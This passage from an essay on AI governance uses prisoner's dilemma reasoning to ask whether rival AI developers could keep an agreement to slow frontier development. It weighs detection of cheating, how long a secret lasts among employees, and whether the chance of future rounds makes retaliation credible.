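The companies may find it hard to settle doubts among themselves because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. The sugar refiners met every week and heard a suspected cheat's explanation. Amodei expects some kinds of coordination to need government support because of the legal restrictions. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, though a company acting alone does not need to hear its rivals' explanations.

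### How developers differ from players in a laboratory

The rarity of exploitation at Harvard is little reassurance about AI companies, because two of the likeliest explanations for it do not apply to them. The Harvard players stood to gain only a few cents from an exploitive strategy, and they chose their moves too quickly to plan much. AI companies have far more money at stake. In September 2026 many people expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion from investors at a valuation of $2 trillion, according to Olson. The companies also have months to decide, with lawyers and analysts to help them.

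High stakes can also favour cooperation. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In prisoner's dilemma terms, cooperation would then have a high ratio of benefit to cost, and rivals could safely forgive a good deal. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, replied that slowing down lets adversaries catch up, which implies a much lower ratio. The two disagree about the payoffs, whereas in an experiment the players would be told what they are.

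A developer also has perhaps only three or four close competitors, so it cannot spread its losses as the fundraising company could. A competitor that cheats successfully could do lasting harm, and a false accusation could end the whole agreement.

Cheating is harder to hide in a large research project than in a laboratory game, because more people are involved. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of revealing it within a year, independently of the others. The secret has a 36% chance of lasting the year if 50 people know, and less than 2% if 200 do. Some employees do speak out. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support work on pacing. An Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning shortly before the September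 endorsements.

But employees can reveal only what they recognise as a violation. If a project breaks the agreement only under one reading, or if several teams have each left out a little, there may be no secret to reveal. Employees who own shares also have a reason to accept the reading that favours the company.

Companies make such decisions in groups, which may weaken each person's sense of responsibility. In Regner's small trust experiment, trustees chose the selfish split more often when it needed a second trustee's agreement. But they had no colleagues who might object or report them, so a committee with a member responsible for safety might behave differently.

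The largest difference may be that developers might not have another round. The share of defections that a player can safely forgive depends on δ, the chance that the game continues. With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, the formula in the theory section gives a limit of 62% when δ is 7/8, 33% when δ is 1/2, and zero when δ is 1/3. When δ is below 1/3, even a partner who never forgives cannot make cooperation worthwhile by retaliating in the next round.

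For AI companies, δ would include the chance that retaliation still matters by the time rivals detect a breach. If a few months of hidden research gave one company a lead that the others could never close, they would have nothing to threaten it with. Frequent reports would let them respond sooner, but in the earlier example one fortnightly report contained too little evidence to act on, and collecting enough took ten weeks.
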